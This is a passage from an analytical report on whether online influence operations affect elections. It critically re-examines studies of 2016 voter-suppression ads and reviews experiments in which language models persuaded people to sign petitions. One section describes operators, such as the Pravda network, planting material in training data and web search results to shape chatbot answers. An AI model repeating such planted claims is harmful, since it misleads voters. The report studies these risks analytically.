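Nobody seems to have published a replication of either Eady and colleagues' study or the holiday study by late 2026. The first would be difficult to repeat because the researchers' agreement with Twitter allowed them to release only their code and a reduced set of data, and collecting similar timelines today would be expensive. The holiday study would be much easier to check because Almond and colleagues have put their data and code online. Anyone could rerun the analysis separately for the seven holidays before Trump entered the race and the eight after. If Republican odds fell just as much on the first seven, tweets supporting Trump would not explain the drop.

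## Measuring effects on turnout and other political action

The Twitter studies mainly measured whether people changed their opinions or their choice of candidate. Content can also affect an election by keeping people from voting. Political scientists have run many large field experiments on turnout, so they know roughly what size of effect to expect.

### How far messages usually move turnout

Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026), in *Big if true*, put the usual effect of attempts to raise turnout at zero to four percentage points. Larger effects are rare, and no technique has consistently produced them.

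Studies that reported larger effects have a poor record of replication. Gelman and colleagues recount that in 2011 a team led by the psychologist Christopher Bryan asked some people how important it was to them "to be a voter" and others how important it was "to vote". The first wording seemed to raise turnout by 11 to 14 percentage points, in experiments with 88 and 214 people. Alan Gerber, Gregory Huber and others then tested the wording in a large field experiment and found approximately no effect. Bryan's team objected that the elections had not been competitive. Gerber and Huber's team repeated the test in closer races, then in still closer ones, and found no effect either time.

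The best evidence on digital ads comes from *The impact of digital advertising on turnout* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2022), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on ads against Trump and for Biden. It targeted 2 million voters in five battleground states whom it considered persuadable, but withheld the ads from a randomly chosen group of them. People assigned to the ads received 754 each on average.

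| Group | Effect on turnout, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Leaning towards Biden | +0.4 | 0.2 |
| Leaning towards Trump | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Black voters | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Latino voters | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The overall effect on turnout was close enough to zero to pass an equivalence test with a limit of a third of a percentage point. Turnout changed little in either group of leaners, but the difference of 0.7 percentage points between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.036). Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues reran the analysis in *A comment on "A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment"* and got the same result. Criticism of Trump may plausibly have discouraged some people who were inclined to vote for him. If so, eight months of it stopped about one in 300 of them from voting.

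Other experiments also found little effect. When Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from people's feeds, their data ruled out turnout effects above about 0.7 percentage points. (They give the limit as 0.0069 percentage points, but that must be a proportion, since no study of this size could be so precise.) According to the Cato Institute's research brief, the team also found no effects among Black or Hispanic users, or among people likely to see many political ads. The creator experiment detected no change in turnout either.

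None of these campaigns tried to stop people from voting, which might be easier than getting them to vote. Staying at home takes no effort, and a person has to believe a false polling date only once to miss the vote. There is some experimental evidence that messages can lower turnout by accident. *Email Mobilization Messages Suppress Turnout Among Black and Latino Voters* (2023) describes a 2016 experiment in which emails meant to encourage voting lowered turnout among Black and Latino voters. So the benchmarks don't rule out an effect from ads that discourage voting, but they make a very large one surprising.

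### Ads that discouraged voting in 2016

Kim and colleagues report an effect much larger than those benchmarks. Their study of Facebook ads used the tracking program and matched voter records described earlier. In all, 10,441 participants completed the survey that accompanied the tracking, and the turnout analysis included about 8,550.

The researchers looked for four kinds of ad:

- calls to boycott the election
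- deception about how or when to vote
- promotion of a third-party candidate
- attacks on a candidate aimed at that candidate's own side

They then compared people who had seen at least one of these ads with people who had seen none. To make the groups alike on the 35 traits, which include race, income, party, candidate preference and past turnout, they used the weighting described earlier, called entropy balancing. For example, if 20% of the exposed group were Black but only 10% of the unexposed group were, each Black person in the unexposed group would count about twice.

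After weighting, turnout was 65.89% among the exposed and 67.75% among the unexposed, a gap of 1.86 points. When the researchers instead paired people who were identical on all 35 traits, the gap was 5.7 points, but they preferred the weighted estimate because so few people had an exact match.

The gap was much wider in some subgroups. The researchers define a minority-majority county as one where more than half the residents are non-White, and a battleground state as one where the winner's margin was under 5 points. Twelve states meet the battleground definition.

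| Group | Exposed minus unexposed, in points |
|---|---|
| Everyone | −1.86 |
| Battleground states | −5.8 |
| Non-White people in battleground states | −7.5 |
| Non-White people in minority-majority counties | −15 |
| Non-White people in minority-majority counties of battleground states | −17.3 |

The people in the last row were also the most heavily targeted. Barncard's *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities* reports that non-White users in contested states received four times as many of these ads as their White neighbours, and nearly ten times as many as White people in White-majority counties elsewhere.

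### The case for direct exposure and subgroups

Kim and colleagues argue that earlier studies found no effects because they measured the wrong things. Neither Bail and colleagues nor Eady and colleagues knew which posts people had seen, and both relied on self-reported views or votes. Kim and colleagues had records of the ads that appeared on people's screens before the vote, as well as official voting records.

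They also object to averaging effects over the whole population. Suppose an advertiser wants Black voters in Milwaukee to stay at home. If the ads work on those voters and affect nobody else, the average effect will be close to zero even though the ads did what the advertiser wanted.

Both arguments are good. The records are better than any the Twitter studies had, and a narrow estimate is appropriate for a narrow campaign. But the estimate depends on why one person saw an ad and her neighbour didn't, which better records of who saw it don't explain.

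### Why some people saw the ads

Advertisers choose their audience partly by what users do, as described in the discussion of tracking tools. Even if they didn't, their choice would not be random, because someone who pays to discourage voting has good reason to look for people who are already unsure whether to vote.

Kim told Barncard that the messages were designed for "communities that already have a level of distrust of government and elections". People with that distrust are presumably less likely to vote even without seeing an ad. If advertisers reached the most distrustful people within each community, exposed people would vote less than unexposed people of the same race, income and party, and the ads would seem to have caused the difference.

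The researchers ran several checks for this. A sensitivity analysis suggested that an unmeasured trait was unlikely to explain the whole gap. They also tested whether exposure to the 2016 ads was associated with turnout in 2012, which the ads could not have affected, and found little sign that it was. This is useful evidence that the exposed group were not simply habitual non-voters. But the weighting already included past turnout, which may partly explain why the groups' 2012 turnout matched. The test also can't detect recent changes. It would miss a woman who voted eagerly for Obama in 2012 but had lost interest by 2016, and she is the kind of person such an advertiser would want to reach.

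People exposed to the ads may also have seen other IRA content. Kim (2018) found that between February and July 2016 the IRA ran about twice as many seemingly non-political ads as political ones, perhaps to recruit an audience for later. Someone who followed an IRA page in the spring would have read its posts for months before the tracking began on 28 September. Those posts could have contributed more to her decision not to vote than the ad that the software recorded.

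### Different comparison groups

The main comparison group combines people who saw other political ads with people who saw none. Kim and colleagues also compared the exposed group with each of these groups separately. Neither comparison found a significant difference in turnout, although turnout was lower in the exposed group than among people who saw only other political ads.

Splitting a comparison group makes each part smaller, so some loss of significance is expected. The second result is still awkward, because an ad that successfully discourages voting should leave people less likely to vote than those who saw nothing. The researchers answer that other political ads raise turnout. People who saw the discouraging ads probably saw some encouraging ones too, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

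That may be right, but ordinary targeting would produce the same pattern. In the 2020 data of Allcott and colleagues (including Kim), people in swing states and people who had voted in 2016 saw more political ads. If campaigns targeted ads similarly in 2016, people who saw other political ads would have had high turnout even if the ads had no effect. Including them in the main comparison group would then raise that group's turnout and make the discouraging ads appear to reduce turnout. Weighting on past turnout should remove some of this bias, but probably not all. The experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues also gives reason to doubt that political ads raise turnout enough to hide a real fall.

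### Boycotts, false instructions and candidates

Two of the four kinds of ad are about candidates, so the effect of all four on turnout is not the same as indirect political influence. Kim's 2018 memo reproduces an ad from 3 November 2016 that urged people interested in African-American history to "Vote Stein" (Jill Stein of the Green Party). If a reader took that advice, Clinton would lose a vote, but the reader would still go to the polls. Including such ads probably makes the estimated effect on turnout smaller than it would be for boycott ads alone.

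Deceptive ads work differently. Kim and colleagues describe a Florida man who posed as the Clinton campaign and told people to "Avoid the line. Vote from home". A court later convicted him. Someone who believed the ad might have thought she had voted. Because it gave a false instruction rather than an argument about a divisive issue, it could work on a committed supporter.

Boycott ads were the most common, according to Barncard. They also fit the definition best, because an ad can say that no candidate represents Black people without naming any candidate. A separate estimate for boycott ads would be more useful here than the combined figure. Kim and colleagues have deposited their data and code, so someone could calculate this estimate.

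The study also doesn't isolate the IRA. Kim told The Badger Herald, a student newspaper, that 17% of the campaigns had links to Russian operations.

### How precise is the 1.86 points?

The published test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.7 points, and so a 95% interval from a fall of 3.2 points to a fall of 0.5. That looks too narrow for the size of the sample. If each of the 8,550 people had simply voted or not voted, the standard error could not have been below about 1.0 points, even with the groups split evenly:

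2 × 0.47 ÷ √8,550 = 0.0102

Here 0.47 is the standard deviation of turnout, a yes-or-no outcome, when about two-thirds of people vote. The likely explanation is that the researchers estimated turnout for people whose details had no exact match in the voter files. Estimated probabilities, such as 0.6 or 0.8, vary less than actual votes, which are 0 or 1. Treating the estimates as actual votes will therefore understate the uncertainty.

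With a standard error of 1.0 points, the interval would run from a fall of 3.9 points to a rise of 0.1, and the result would no longer be statistically significant. This is an inference from the published figures and could be checked against the deposited data. If it is right, the evidence for any effect is weaker than the paper's p-value of 0.006 suggests, though 1.86 is still a reasonable estimate.

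### Seventeen points

A fall of 1.86 points is within the range that Gelman and colleagues give for turnout interventions, though in the opposite direction, while a fall of 17.3 points is more than four times the top of that range. If 65% of this subgroup would otherwise have voted, the larger fall would mean that the ads stopped more than a quarter of those voters from voting.

Participants probably saw few of the ads. Kim and colleagues identified 59,771, which is about four to six per participant if that figure counts every time an ad appeared on a screen. The heavily targeted people saw more, but almost certainly fewer than the 754 ads that Acronym sent each voter.

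The gains from targeting that Kim and colleagues cite are too small to explain the difference between 1.86 and 17.3 points. In experiments, targeting by issue made persuasion 70% more effective, and in marketing studies, targeting raised profits by up to 183%. A 70% increase would turn 1.86 points into 3.2, and a 183% increase would turn it into 5.3.

The geographic pattern is also odd. About 29% of Americans lived in the twelve battleground states. If the same share of exposed people lived there, a fall of 5.8 points in those states would account for nearly all of the national fall of 1.86 points, leaving almost no effect in the other 38 states. This might be because people in battleground states received more of the ads, but they also received more of every other kind of campaigning, which could explain the difference instead.

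University publicity and press reports mostly quote a different figure, 14.2 points, which is even harder to interpret. It compares non-White people in minority-majority counties of battleground states who saw the ads with White people in White-majority counties of other states who did not. These groups differ in race and location as well as in exposure to the ads. Kim and colleagues put the ordinary turnout gap between White and non-White Americans in 2016 at about 12 points, so a gap of roughly that size would have existed without any ads.

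The 17.3-point figure at least compares people of the same broad racial group in the same kind of place. But if both figures come from the same model, they imply, strangely, that turnout was about 3 points higher among unexposed non-White people in these counties than among unexposed White people elsewhere (17.3 − 14.2). Kim and colleagues noticed the high turnout among unexposed non-White people in minority-majority counties and suggest that local get-out-the-vote efforts may explain it. The unexposed people in this small subgroup may also have happened to be keen voters, in which case much of the 17.3-point difference was not caused by the ads.

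The researchers also compared this subgroup's exposed members with people of the same race in the same places who had not seen the ads, and with White people elsewhere who had. Turnout was lowest in the group that was both targeted and exposed. But the people who had not seen the ads may have differed from those who had in the interests that advertisers used to choose their audience. The researchers acknowledge that perfectly precise targeting would leave no comparable people who had not seen the ads.

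### How small samples exaggerate

Kim and colleagues warn that the estimates for some subgroups are imprecise. A striking estimate from a small group is much more likely to be too large than too small.

Suppose a subgroup has 300 people, half of whom saw the ads, and the ads lowered turnout by 3 percentage points, from a base of about 60%. The standard error would be 5.7 points, so an estimate would have to be larger than about 11 points in either direction to be statistically significant. That would happen about 8% of the time. When it did, the average size of the estimate would be nearly 14 points, more than four times the true effect, and about one in thirteen of the significant results would have the wrong sign.

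Researchers and journals pay more attention to significant results, and in a small sample only exaggerated estimates can be significant. Gelman and colleagues call this the statistical significance filter. For example, in the "be a voter" experiments, with 214 people and turnout of about 80%, an estimated effect had to reach roughly 11 percentage points to be significant. If the true effect was in the normal range for turnout, the estimate could not have been both correct and significant.

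The second cause of exaggeration is the number of choices researchers make in an analysis, which Gelman and colleagues call forking paths. Someone studying the 2016 ads has to decide which ads count, who belongs in the comparison group, how close a state must be to count as a battleground and which subgroups to look at. Even if each choice is sensible and the researcher runs only one analysis, the result can be exaggerated if the data influenced the choices. Kim and colleagues chose their subgroups less arbitrarily than most, because they picked the people the ads had targeted, but the numbers were still small.

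A cautious reader would adjust the subgroup estimate of 17.3 points a long way towards the overall estimate of 1.86. The size of the adjustment depends on the subgroup's size and on how much effects really differ between groups. Given the benchmarks, even a true effect of 2 to 4 points among the most targeted people would be remarkable.

### The 4.7 million votes

The most widely repeated number from the study is that the ads cost about 4.7 million votes. Kim and colleagues put it in their brief for journalists, and Barncard's article for the university has it too. The arithmetic seems to be:

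250,000,000 adults × 0.0186 = 4,650,000

That applies an effect among people who saw the ads to every adult in the country, including people like those in the study's comparison group, who had not seen them.

The paper seems to make a similar slip when it gives Clinton's 2% lead in the popular vote as 4.9 million votes. That number is 2% of all adults, but only about 137 million people voted, and her actual lead was about 2.9 million.

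The main text of the paper does not give the share of participants who saw at least one of the ads. The correct total depends directly on it:

| Share of adults who saw the ads | Votes lost, if the ads caused the whole gap |
|---|---|
| 5% | 230,000 |
| 10% | 465,000 |
| 25% | 1.2 million |
| 50% | 2.3 million |
| 100% | 4.7 million |

The estimate itself is also uncertain. With 25% exposed, even the narrow published interval corresponds to a range of about 330,000 to 2 million votes.

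A rough upper bound for the IRA's ads alone is about 212,000 lost votes across the country. This assumes that all 11.4 million people who saw the ads saw at least one that discouraged voting, that they saw it before the election, and that their turnout fell by 1.86 points as a result. The real number would be well below that, since most of the views came after the election and many of the ads had nothing to do with voting.

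Kim and colleagues point out that Trump won Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania by less than 1%. The effect of a 1.86-point fall in turnout among people who saw the ads also depends on how many people saw them. Wisconsin had about 4.5 million adults, and Trump won it by about 22,700 votes. If a quarter of the adults saw the ads, turnout would have fallen by about 21,000 votes. If those people would have split 80–20 for Clinton, she would have lost a net total of about 12,600 votes, too few to change the result. If half of the adults saw the ads, her net loss would have been about 25,000, which is enough. So even someone who accepts the 1.86-point estimate can't tell from the published figures whether the ads decided Wisconsin.

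Aggarwal and colleagues think it implausible that Russia's Facebook ads changed turnout enough to affect the election's outcome, because Acronym's $8.9 million ad campaign had so little effect in 2020. They put Russia's spending at $150,000, somewhat more than Facebook's first figure. Their argument is convincing for ads bought at ordinary prices and written to persuade, but less so for false voting instructions, which Acronym did not use.

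The paper describes the average effect as small and recommends caution about causes. This fits the evidence better than Kim's statement to The Badger Herald that the study was "a smoking gun that closes and ends the discussion". The study is a good record of who received these ads. It provides some evidence that they lowered turnout a little, but not enough to support either the 17-point figure or the 4.7 million figure.

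### Do conversations with AI lead people to act?

People wrote the 2016 ads, which could not respond to readers. With a language model, readers can discuss what is stopping them from acting and how to get around it. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether such conversations get people to act in the two British petition experiments described earlier, with 8,000 responses in September 2025 and 9,950 in March 2026. The petitions were mostly about public issues, such as the voting system, facial recognition and the ban on work for asylum seekers.

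After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign the petition by going to a separate page, entering their name and email address, agreeing to receive emails from the organisation behind it and pressing a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. They also gave participants several chances to help the organisation.

| Action | Study | Effect of a persuasive conversation |
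|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | 2025 | +12.8 points |
| Signing the petition | 2026 | +19.7 points |
| Keeping a donation with the organisation instead of switching it to another charity | 2025 | +11.3 points |
| Giving a 25p donation to the organisation | 2026 | +6.1 points |
| Share of own bonus donated | 2025 | +4.9 points, or about 8p |
| Clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money | 2025 | +2.3 clicks |

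The effects were smaller for actions that demanded more of participants. The conversations had less effect on giving up part of a bonus, or on tedious clicking, than on signing a petition or redirecting somebody else's money. The clicking result is no longer statistically significant if one petition, about child poverty, is excluded. The units differ, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to expect a smaller effect on voting, which can require an hour in a queue.

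### Whether a change of attitude predicted action

In two studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most petition signatures. The first study compared 15 combinations of model and instruction, and the correlation between a combination's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05. The second compared eight strategies, and the correlation was 0.18.

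Both figures are imprecise, with approximate 95% intervals of −0.47 to 0.55 in the first study and −0.60 to 0.79 in the second. The results for individual strategies are more informative. In the second study, telling the model to give facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. Signing rose the most, by 23.7 points, when the model could choose freely among all the strategies.

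Self-reported learning follows the same pattern. In versions where participants said they learnt more, attitudes moved further (a correlation of 0.87 in the first study), but signing did not rise (−0.15). Participants gave these ratings after the conversation, so the ratings can't prove that learning changed their attitudes, but they fit the earlier finding that signing rose mainly among people who already supported the petition.

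Nearly all the survey experiments measured attitudes, and they found that facts were among the most effective tools. Those results may not apply to turnout, because an operator who wanted to change turnout would have little reason to argue with opponents. He could instead help people who already agreed with him make a plan to vote, or give the other side's half-hearted supporters reasons not to vote. The petition experiments are evidence that a model can help people who already agree follow through on a small online task, but they did not test whether a model can discourage the other side's supporters.

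### From petitions to votes

A petition is a favourable test for the model because the conversation was about signing and participants could sign immediately afterwards, on the same screen. An election may be weeks away. By then, much of the effect will have faded, and the voter has to remember to vote, travel and possibly find her identification. As in the other survey experiments, the researchers also paid participants for their attention. They suggest that getting people to engage may matter more than choosing the right technique.

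The researchers reviewed other petition experiments and found that the effects in their own study were comparable to those of canvassers and direct messages, and often larger. Canvassers and direct messages have long been tested on turnout, where effects above four percentage points are rare. If a model has a similar advantage over them in raising turnout, it might increase turnout among people who talk to it by a few points rather than 20.

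Researchers could measure this directly by offering registered voters a conversation, randomly assigning its subject and looking up afterwards who voted. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a 2-point change from a base turnout of 65% would take about 9,000 people in each group, if everyone had the conversation. That is about twice the size of the larger petition study. A study of indirect influence would need the model to discuss policing or asylum without mentioning a candidate or asking anyone to vote. The effect would probably be even smaller, so the study would have to be much larger.

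## Effects that reach people who never saw the content

A woman who reads a dozen AI-generated posts about attacks on police officers may bring the subject up at dinner. Her husband has no social media account, so a researcher would count him as unexposed, but what she tells him could still change his vote. Spillover like this makes the usual comparison between exposed and unexposed people unreliable, because the unexposed group no longer shows what would have happened without the content.

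If the posts move exposed people by 0.05 SD, and hearing from those people moves their contacts in the control group by 0.02 SD, comparing the two groups gives 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 SD. The researcher therefore misses two-fifths of the effect on the people who saw the posts.

The error in the total effect is larger. If a quarter of the population saw the posts and everyone else knows someone who did, the average person moved by 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.0275 SD. A researcher who multiplies the 0.03 SD difference between the two groups by a quarter gets 0.0075 SD, about 27% of the true figure.

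Spillover makes an estimate too low when it moves the control group in the same direction as the treated group, and too high when it moves the control group in the opposite direction. If the content moves the treated group by 0.05 SD, but their angry posts about immigration annoy liberal relatives in the control group and move that group 0.02 SD the other way, the comparison will show an effect of 0.07 SD.

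A small experiment may avoid this bias but still miss the spillover. Velez and colleagues' 3,160 chatbot users lived in three large states, so few of them could have known each other, and the control group was probably almost unaffected. But the researchers did not survey the participants' friends, so the results leave out any effect on those friends. When an operation reaches tens of millions of people, most people who didn't see the content will know someone who did.

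### Conversation and resharing

Resharing leaves the best records. Someone who receives a retweet of an IRA post has seen the content, so this counts as exposure rather than spillover if the researcher can record it. Screenshots and paraphrases are much harder to trace. Eady and colleagues counted only posts and acknowledge that their study can't cover images and videos that people shared in other ways.

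None of the four Twitter studies measured what people said to each other offline, so the effect of those conversations about the IRA's posts is unknown. The total effect could be large even if each conversation has a small one. If every exposed person moves by 0.05 SD and shifts each of three friends by 0.02 SD, the friends move by a combined 0.06 SD, more than the person who read the posts. Chatbot replies are private and give people less to reshare, so their effect on people who never saw them would depend more on conversation.

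### Journalists who quote false accounts

News stories carried some of the IRA's tweets to people who had never used Twitter. For *The Twitter Exploit* (2018), a University of Wisconsin–Madison team led by Josephine Lukito and Chris Wells searched 33 major American news outlets for the IRA's 100 most retweeted accounts. They found tweets from these accounts in 116 articles from 32 of the outlets. Five accounts supplied 78% of the references. Reporters mostly quoted the tweets as examples of public opinion, and few of the tweets contained false information. In 12% of the articles, the IRA account was the only source of news.

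These numbers measure appearances, not effects on readers, and they are small for outlets that each published thousands of articles. The articles also can't have had much influence on the 2016 vote, because most came out after it. CJR's *Most major outlets have used Russian tweets as sources for partisan opinion*, by the same team, reports that only 5% of the stories were about the election. Most covered subjects such as racism and health care.

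One of the team's examples suggests that some stories would have been much the same without the IRA. In March 2017 The Washington Post wrote about a photograph of a Muslim woman walking past a victim of a terrorist attack, and embedded an IRA tweet that accused her of indifference, an accusation real people were already making. After Twitter closed the account, the newspaper replaced the tweet with one in which the white nationalist Richard Spencer had posted the same picture, and did not change the rest of the story.

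Being quoted may also have helped the accounts themselves. CNN (2018) pointed out that reporters who embedded harmless jokes from the IRA's @wokeluisa account gave it credibility and a larger audience. The account could then use both for its political posts.

Operators can also write the articles themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT and seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that a small Florida newspaper ran a column by one of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", warning Americans about the consequences of war with Iran. Platform records would not include a subscriber who read the column in the printed newspaper. OpenAI counted the articles but did not report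 any effect on readers.

### Changing what the news covers

An operation could also affect people by making an issue more prominent in the news. If extra coverage of crime moves everyone by 0.04 SD and the operation's posts add 0.01 SD among those who read them, a comparison of readers with non-readers shows only the 0.01 SD.

*Troll Factories* (Linvill and Warren, 2018) describes how the IRA tried to shape the American political agenda between June 2015 and December 2017. It sorts the agency's Twitter accounts into right trolls, left trolls, news feeds, fearmongers and "hashtag gamers", which played hashtag word games. The paper documents the agency's methods, but it is still conjecture whether they changed what American journalists covered. An experiment with real news outlets, described below, does show that a few articles can change what people discuss.

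### False impressions of what most people think

Suppose a local news story about a refugee centre has 40 comments, evenly split for and against. If an operator adds 20 comments against it, the share against rises from 50% to 67%. A reader who takes the comments as a sample of her neighbours' views will think the centre is unpopular. If she supports it, she may keep quiet, begin to doubt her view, or decide that voting is pointless because her side has lost.

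The IRA's tweets could have created this impression through the press. Lukito, Suk and colleagues found in *The Wolves in Sheep's Clothing* that most of the IRA tweets in news stories appeared alongside other tweets as examples of public opinion. Readers of such a story would be judging public opinion partly from tweets written by IRA staff in St Petersburg.

Language models make it easier to fake a crowd. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the US. The operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. This is evidence that people are trying the method, but its effect on readers' beliefs about what most people think is conjecture. Researchers could test it by asking people whether they agree with a policy and what share of their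 state they think agrees. Most of the studies described so far measured only people's own agreement.

### Planted material in chatbot answers

Planted material can reach a chatbot's answers within hours if the chatbot finds it by searching the web. It takes months if the material gets there through the text a developer uses to train the model.

There is good evidence that content can influence a model's answers through its training data when a government controls much of what people publish in a language. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies, including a search for state-coordinated media in public training data and an audit of commercial models. It found that models answer more favourably about governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This does not show that a foreign operator could do the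 same in English, where planted text competes with far more independent writing.

Some operators may be trying to influence language models by getting content into training data. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of items with the help of AI tools. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab found the network's material in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training. DFRLab considers the network almost certainly intended to influence language models.

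Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's false claims. The company NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that they did so in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times from each of two locations, and 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. About another 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning or as one side of a dispute. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation.

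The citations came almost entirely from narrow questions that matched Pravda stories on subjects reliable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is a "data void", a lack of good information on a subject, rather than deliberate manipulation of the models. Their evidence cannot clearly distinguish the two, because an operator who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to write about subjects nobody else covers, which would produce the same result. The 5% figure is also uncertain because it rests on 13 questions asked on one day in April 2025. But their more practical finding, that few users would see this material when asking ordinary questions, seems right.

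New claims are a harder case. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a video, probably made with AI, that falsely accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. It appeared on 20 October 2026 and had more than 850,000 viewers in a day. The next morning, Google's AI Overview, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when NewsGuard asked about it. They must have found it by searching, since companies don't retrain models overnight. The video names a candidate, so this is not indirect influence, but a false story about a crime by immigrants could spread in the same way.

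Chatbots handle older falsehoods better. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, in which six chatbots consistently refused to endorse well-known false claims about voting, though they got some details wrong. Those claims have been around for years and many rebuttals are online, while the Talarico video was a day old.

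Researchers have measured what chatbots answer, but they asked the questions themselves. No one outside the chatbot companies knows how many voters asked the same things or whether the answers changed their views, and the companies may not know either.

### Distrust caused by news of the operation

An operation that persuades nobody may still do damage when people hear about it. A voter who learns that Russians posed as Americans online may trust elections less, or suspect that people who disagree with her are foreign agents. Eady and colleagues raise this possibility after finding no meaningful effect of the Russian tweets they studied. Their study could not have detected this kind of harm, because news of the operation reached both people who had seen the tweets and people who had not.

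Alyukov and colleagues cite three studies to support the claim that panic about disinformation can lower trust in the media, make people sceptical of reliable reports and increase support for repressive policies. Any estimate of how much distrust the exposure of the IRA caused would be conjecture. Facebook disclosed the ads ten months after the 2016 vote, so the disclosure could have affected only later elections.

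Some operators seem to welcome the attention. According to Alyukov and colleagues, Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their own influence, partly to justify their budgets, and one flooded fact-checkers with requests to debunk its material. Researchers and journalists who overstate an operation's effects may therefore be helping it. Survey experiments could measure the effect of such overstatement quite easily. Researchers could give some participants an accurate account of an operation, others an alarming one and the rest an unrelated article, then ask them all how much they trust elections.

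### Randomising whole communities

If people influence their neighbours, researchers can assign content to whole towns instead of individuals. They then compare everyone in the chosen towns, including people who never saw the content, with everyone in the other towns. In the earlier example, this comparison would give the full 0.0275 SD.

The design needs many more people, because residents of a town resemble each other and surveying another hundred of them adds less information than surveying a hundred strangers. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

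1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of people surveyed in each town and r is the correlation between the opinions of people in the same town. With 100 people per town and a correlation of 0.02 (an invented but modest figure), the sample must be 2.98 times as large. Detecting 0.0275 SD with individual assignment would take about 20,800 people per group. With towns it would take about 62,000, spread over 620 towns in each group. A good baseline survey would reduce both numbers.

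Another problem with assigning content by town is that posts will reach other towns, because people follow accounts from all over the country. A platform could instead divide its users into clusters that mostly follow each other and assign content to clusters, though some users will still follow accounts in other clusters.

### Varying the share of people assigned

Researchers can also vary how many people in each town receive the content. They randomly assign each town a share of residents, such as none, a quarter or three-quarters, and then choose at random which residents to include. The table gives invented results.

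| Share of the town assigned | Change among people assigned | Change among everyone else | Average change in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter | 0.05 SD | 0.02 SD | 0.0275 SD |
| Three-quarters | 0.08 SD | 0.05 SD | 0.0725 SD |

In both kinds of treated town, the people assigned to receive the content differ from their neighbours by 0.03 SD, so an ordinary experiment comparing those two groups would give the same answer in either. Researchers can detect that the neighbours changed too only by comparing them with people in towns where nobody received the content. The last row shows that spillover can grow as more people see the content, so a small trial may not accurately predict the effect of a large operation.

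### Randomising when news outlets publish

Neither design works for national news, which reaches every town at once. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, solved this by randomising time. They recruited 48 American news outlets, mostly small, including The Nation and Truthout. Of these, 33 took part in the main experiments and the others in trial runs. Each experiment had five steps:

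1. The researchers chose one of 11 policy areas, among them race, immigration, abortion and climate.
2. Between two and five outlets volunteered, agreed on a specific subject within that area and wrote about one article each.
3. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news on the subject. They would not have used a week when the president was due to speak about immigration for an experiment on immigration.
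4. A coin toss decided in which of the two weeks the outlets would publish, usually on the Tuesday. In the other week, the outlets tried not to cover the subject more than usual.
5. The researchers counted every tweet in the policy area for six days in each week.

Everyone in the country was in the treatment group one week and in the control group the other, so it did not matter who talked to whom. The drawback was a small sample, because each experiment counted as a single observation even though it could affect millions of people. The researchers ran 35 experiments between October 2014 and March 2016.

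| Outcome | Average effect of publishing |
|---|---|
| Articles in the policy area | 2.94 more (10.66 instead of 7.72) |
| Page views on the subject | 26,720 more |
| Tweets on the articles' specific subject | About 570 more |
| Tweets in the policy area, first day | 4,442 more (19.4%) |
| Tweets in the policy area, all six days | 13,166 more |
| People tweeting in the policy area, first day | 3,287 more (23.9%) |
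| Balance of opinion in those tweets | 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' position |

The researchers report a six-day rise of 62.7% relative to one day's tweets, which is 10.4% relative to the whole period. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans, for men and women, and in all four regions of the country. It had faded to about zero by the sixth day.

Three articles in small magazines produced about one extra tweet for every two page views. Few readers of an article tweet about it, and only about one in 23 of the extra tweets concerned the articles' own subject, so most of the extra tweets probably came from people who had joined the wider discussion without opening any of the articles. Comparing readers with non-readers would miss this effect. The ratio is rough, because some outlets did not share their page views and the researchers think their model underestimates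 the number.

A ratio that high is also a reason to wonder whether 13,166 is too large. Because each observation cost so much, King and colleagues kept adding experiments until the result was statistically significant at three sample sizes in a row, then stopped. They ran simulations to check the risk of a false positive, but a study with this kind of rule is more likely to stop when its estimate happens to be high. The researchers describe a rough confidence interval from near zero to about twice the estimate, which would be from almost no extra tweets to about 26,000.

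The shift in opinion is even less certain. It was statistically significant only when the researchers tested five or six days together, and they had not designed the study to detect it. They also note that the shift may have come from people who already agreed with the articles speaking up, rather than from anyone changing their mind. The experiment did not measure votes or turnout. The researchers add that a new episode of the television drama *Scandal* produced about a hundred times as much Twitter activity as their articles did.

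### What a study of AI content would need

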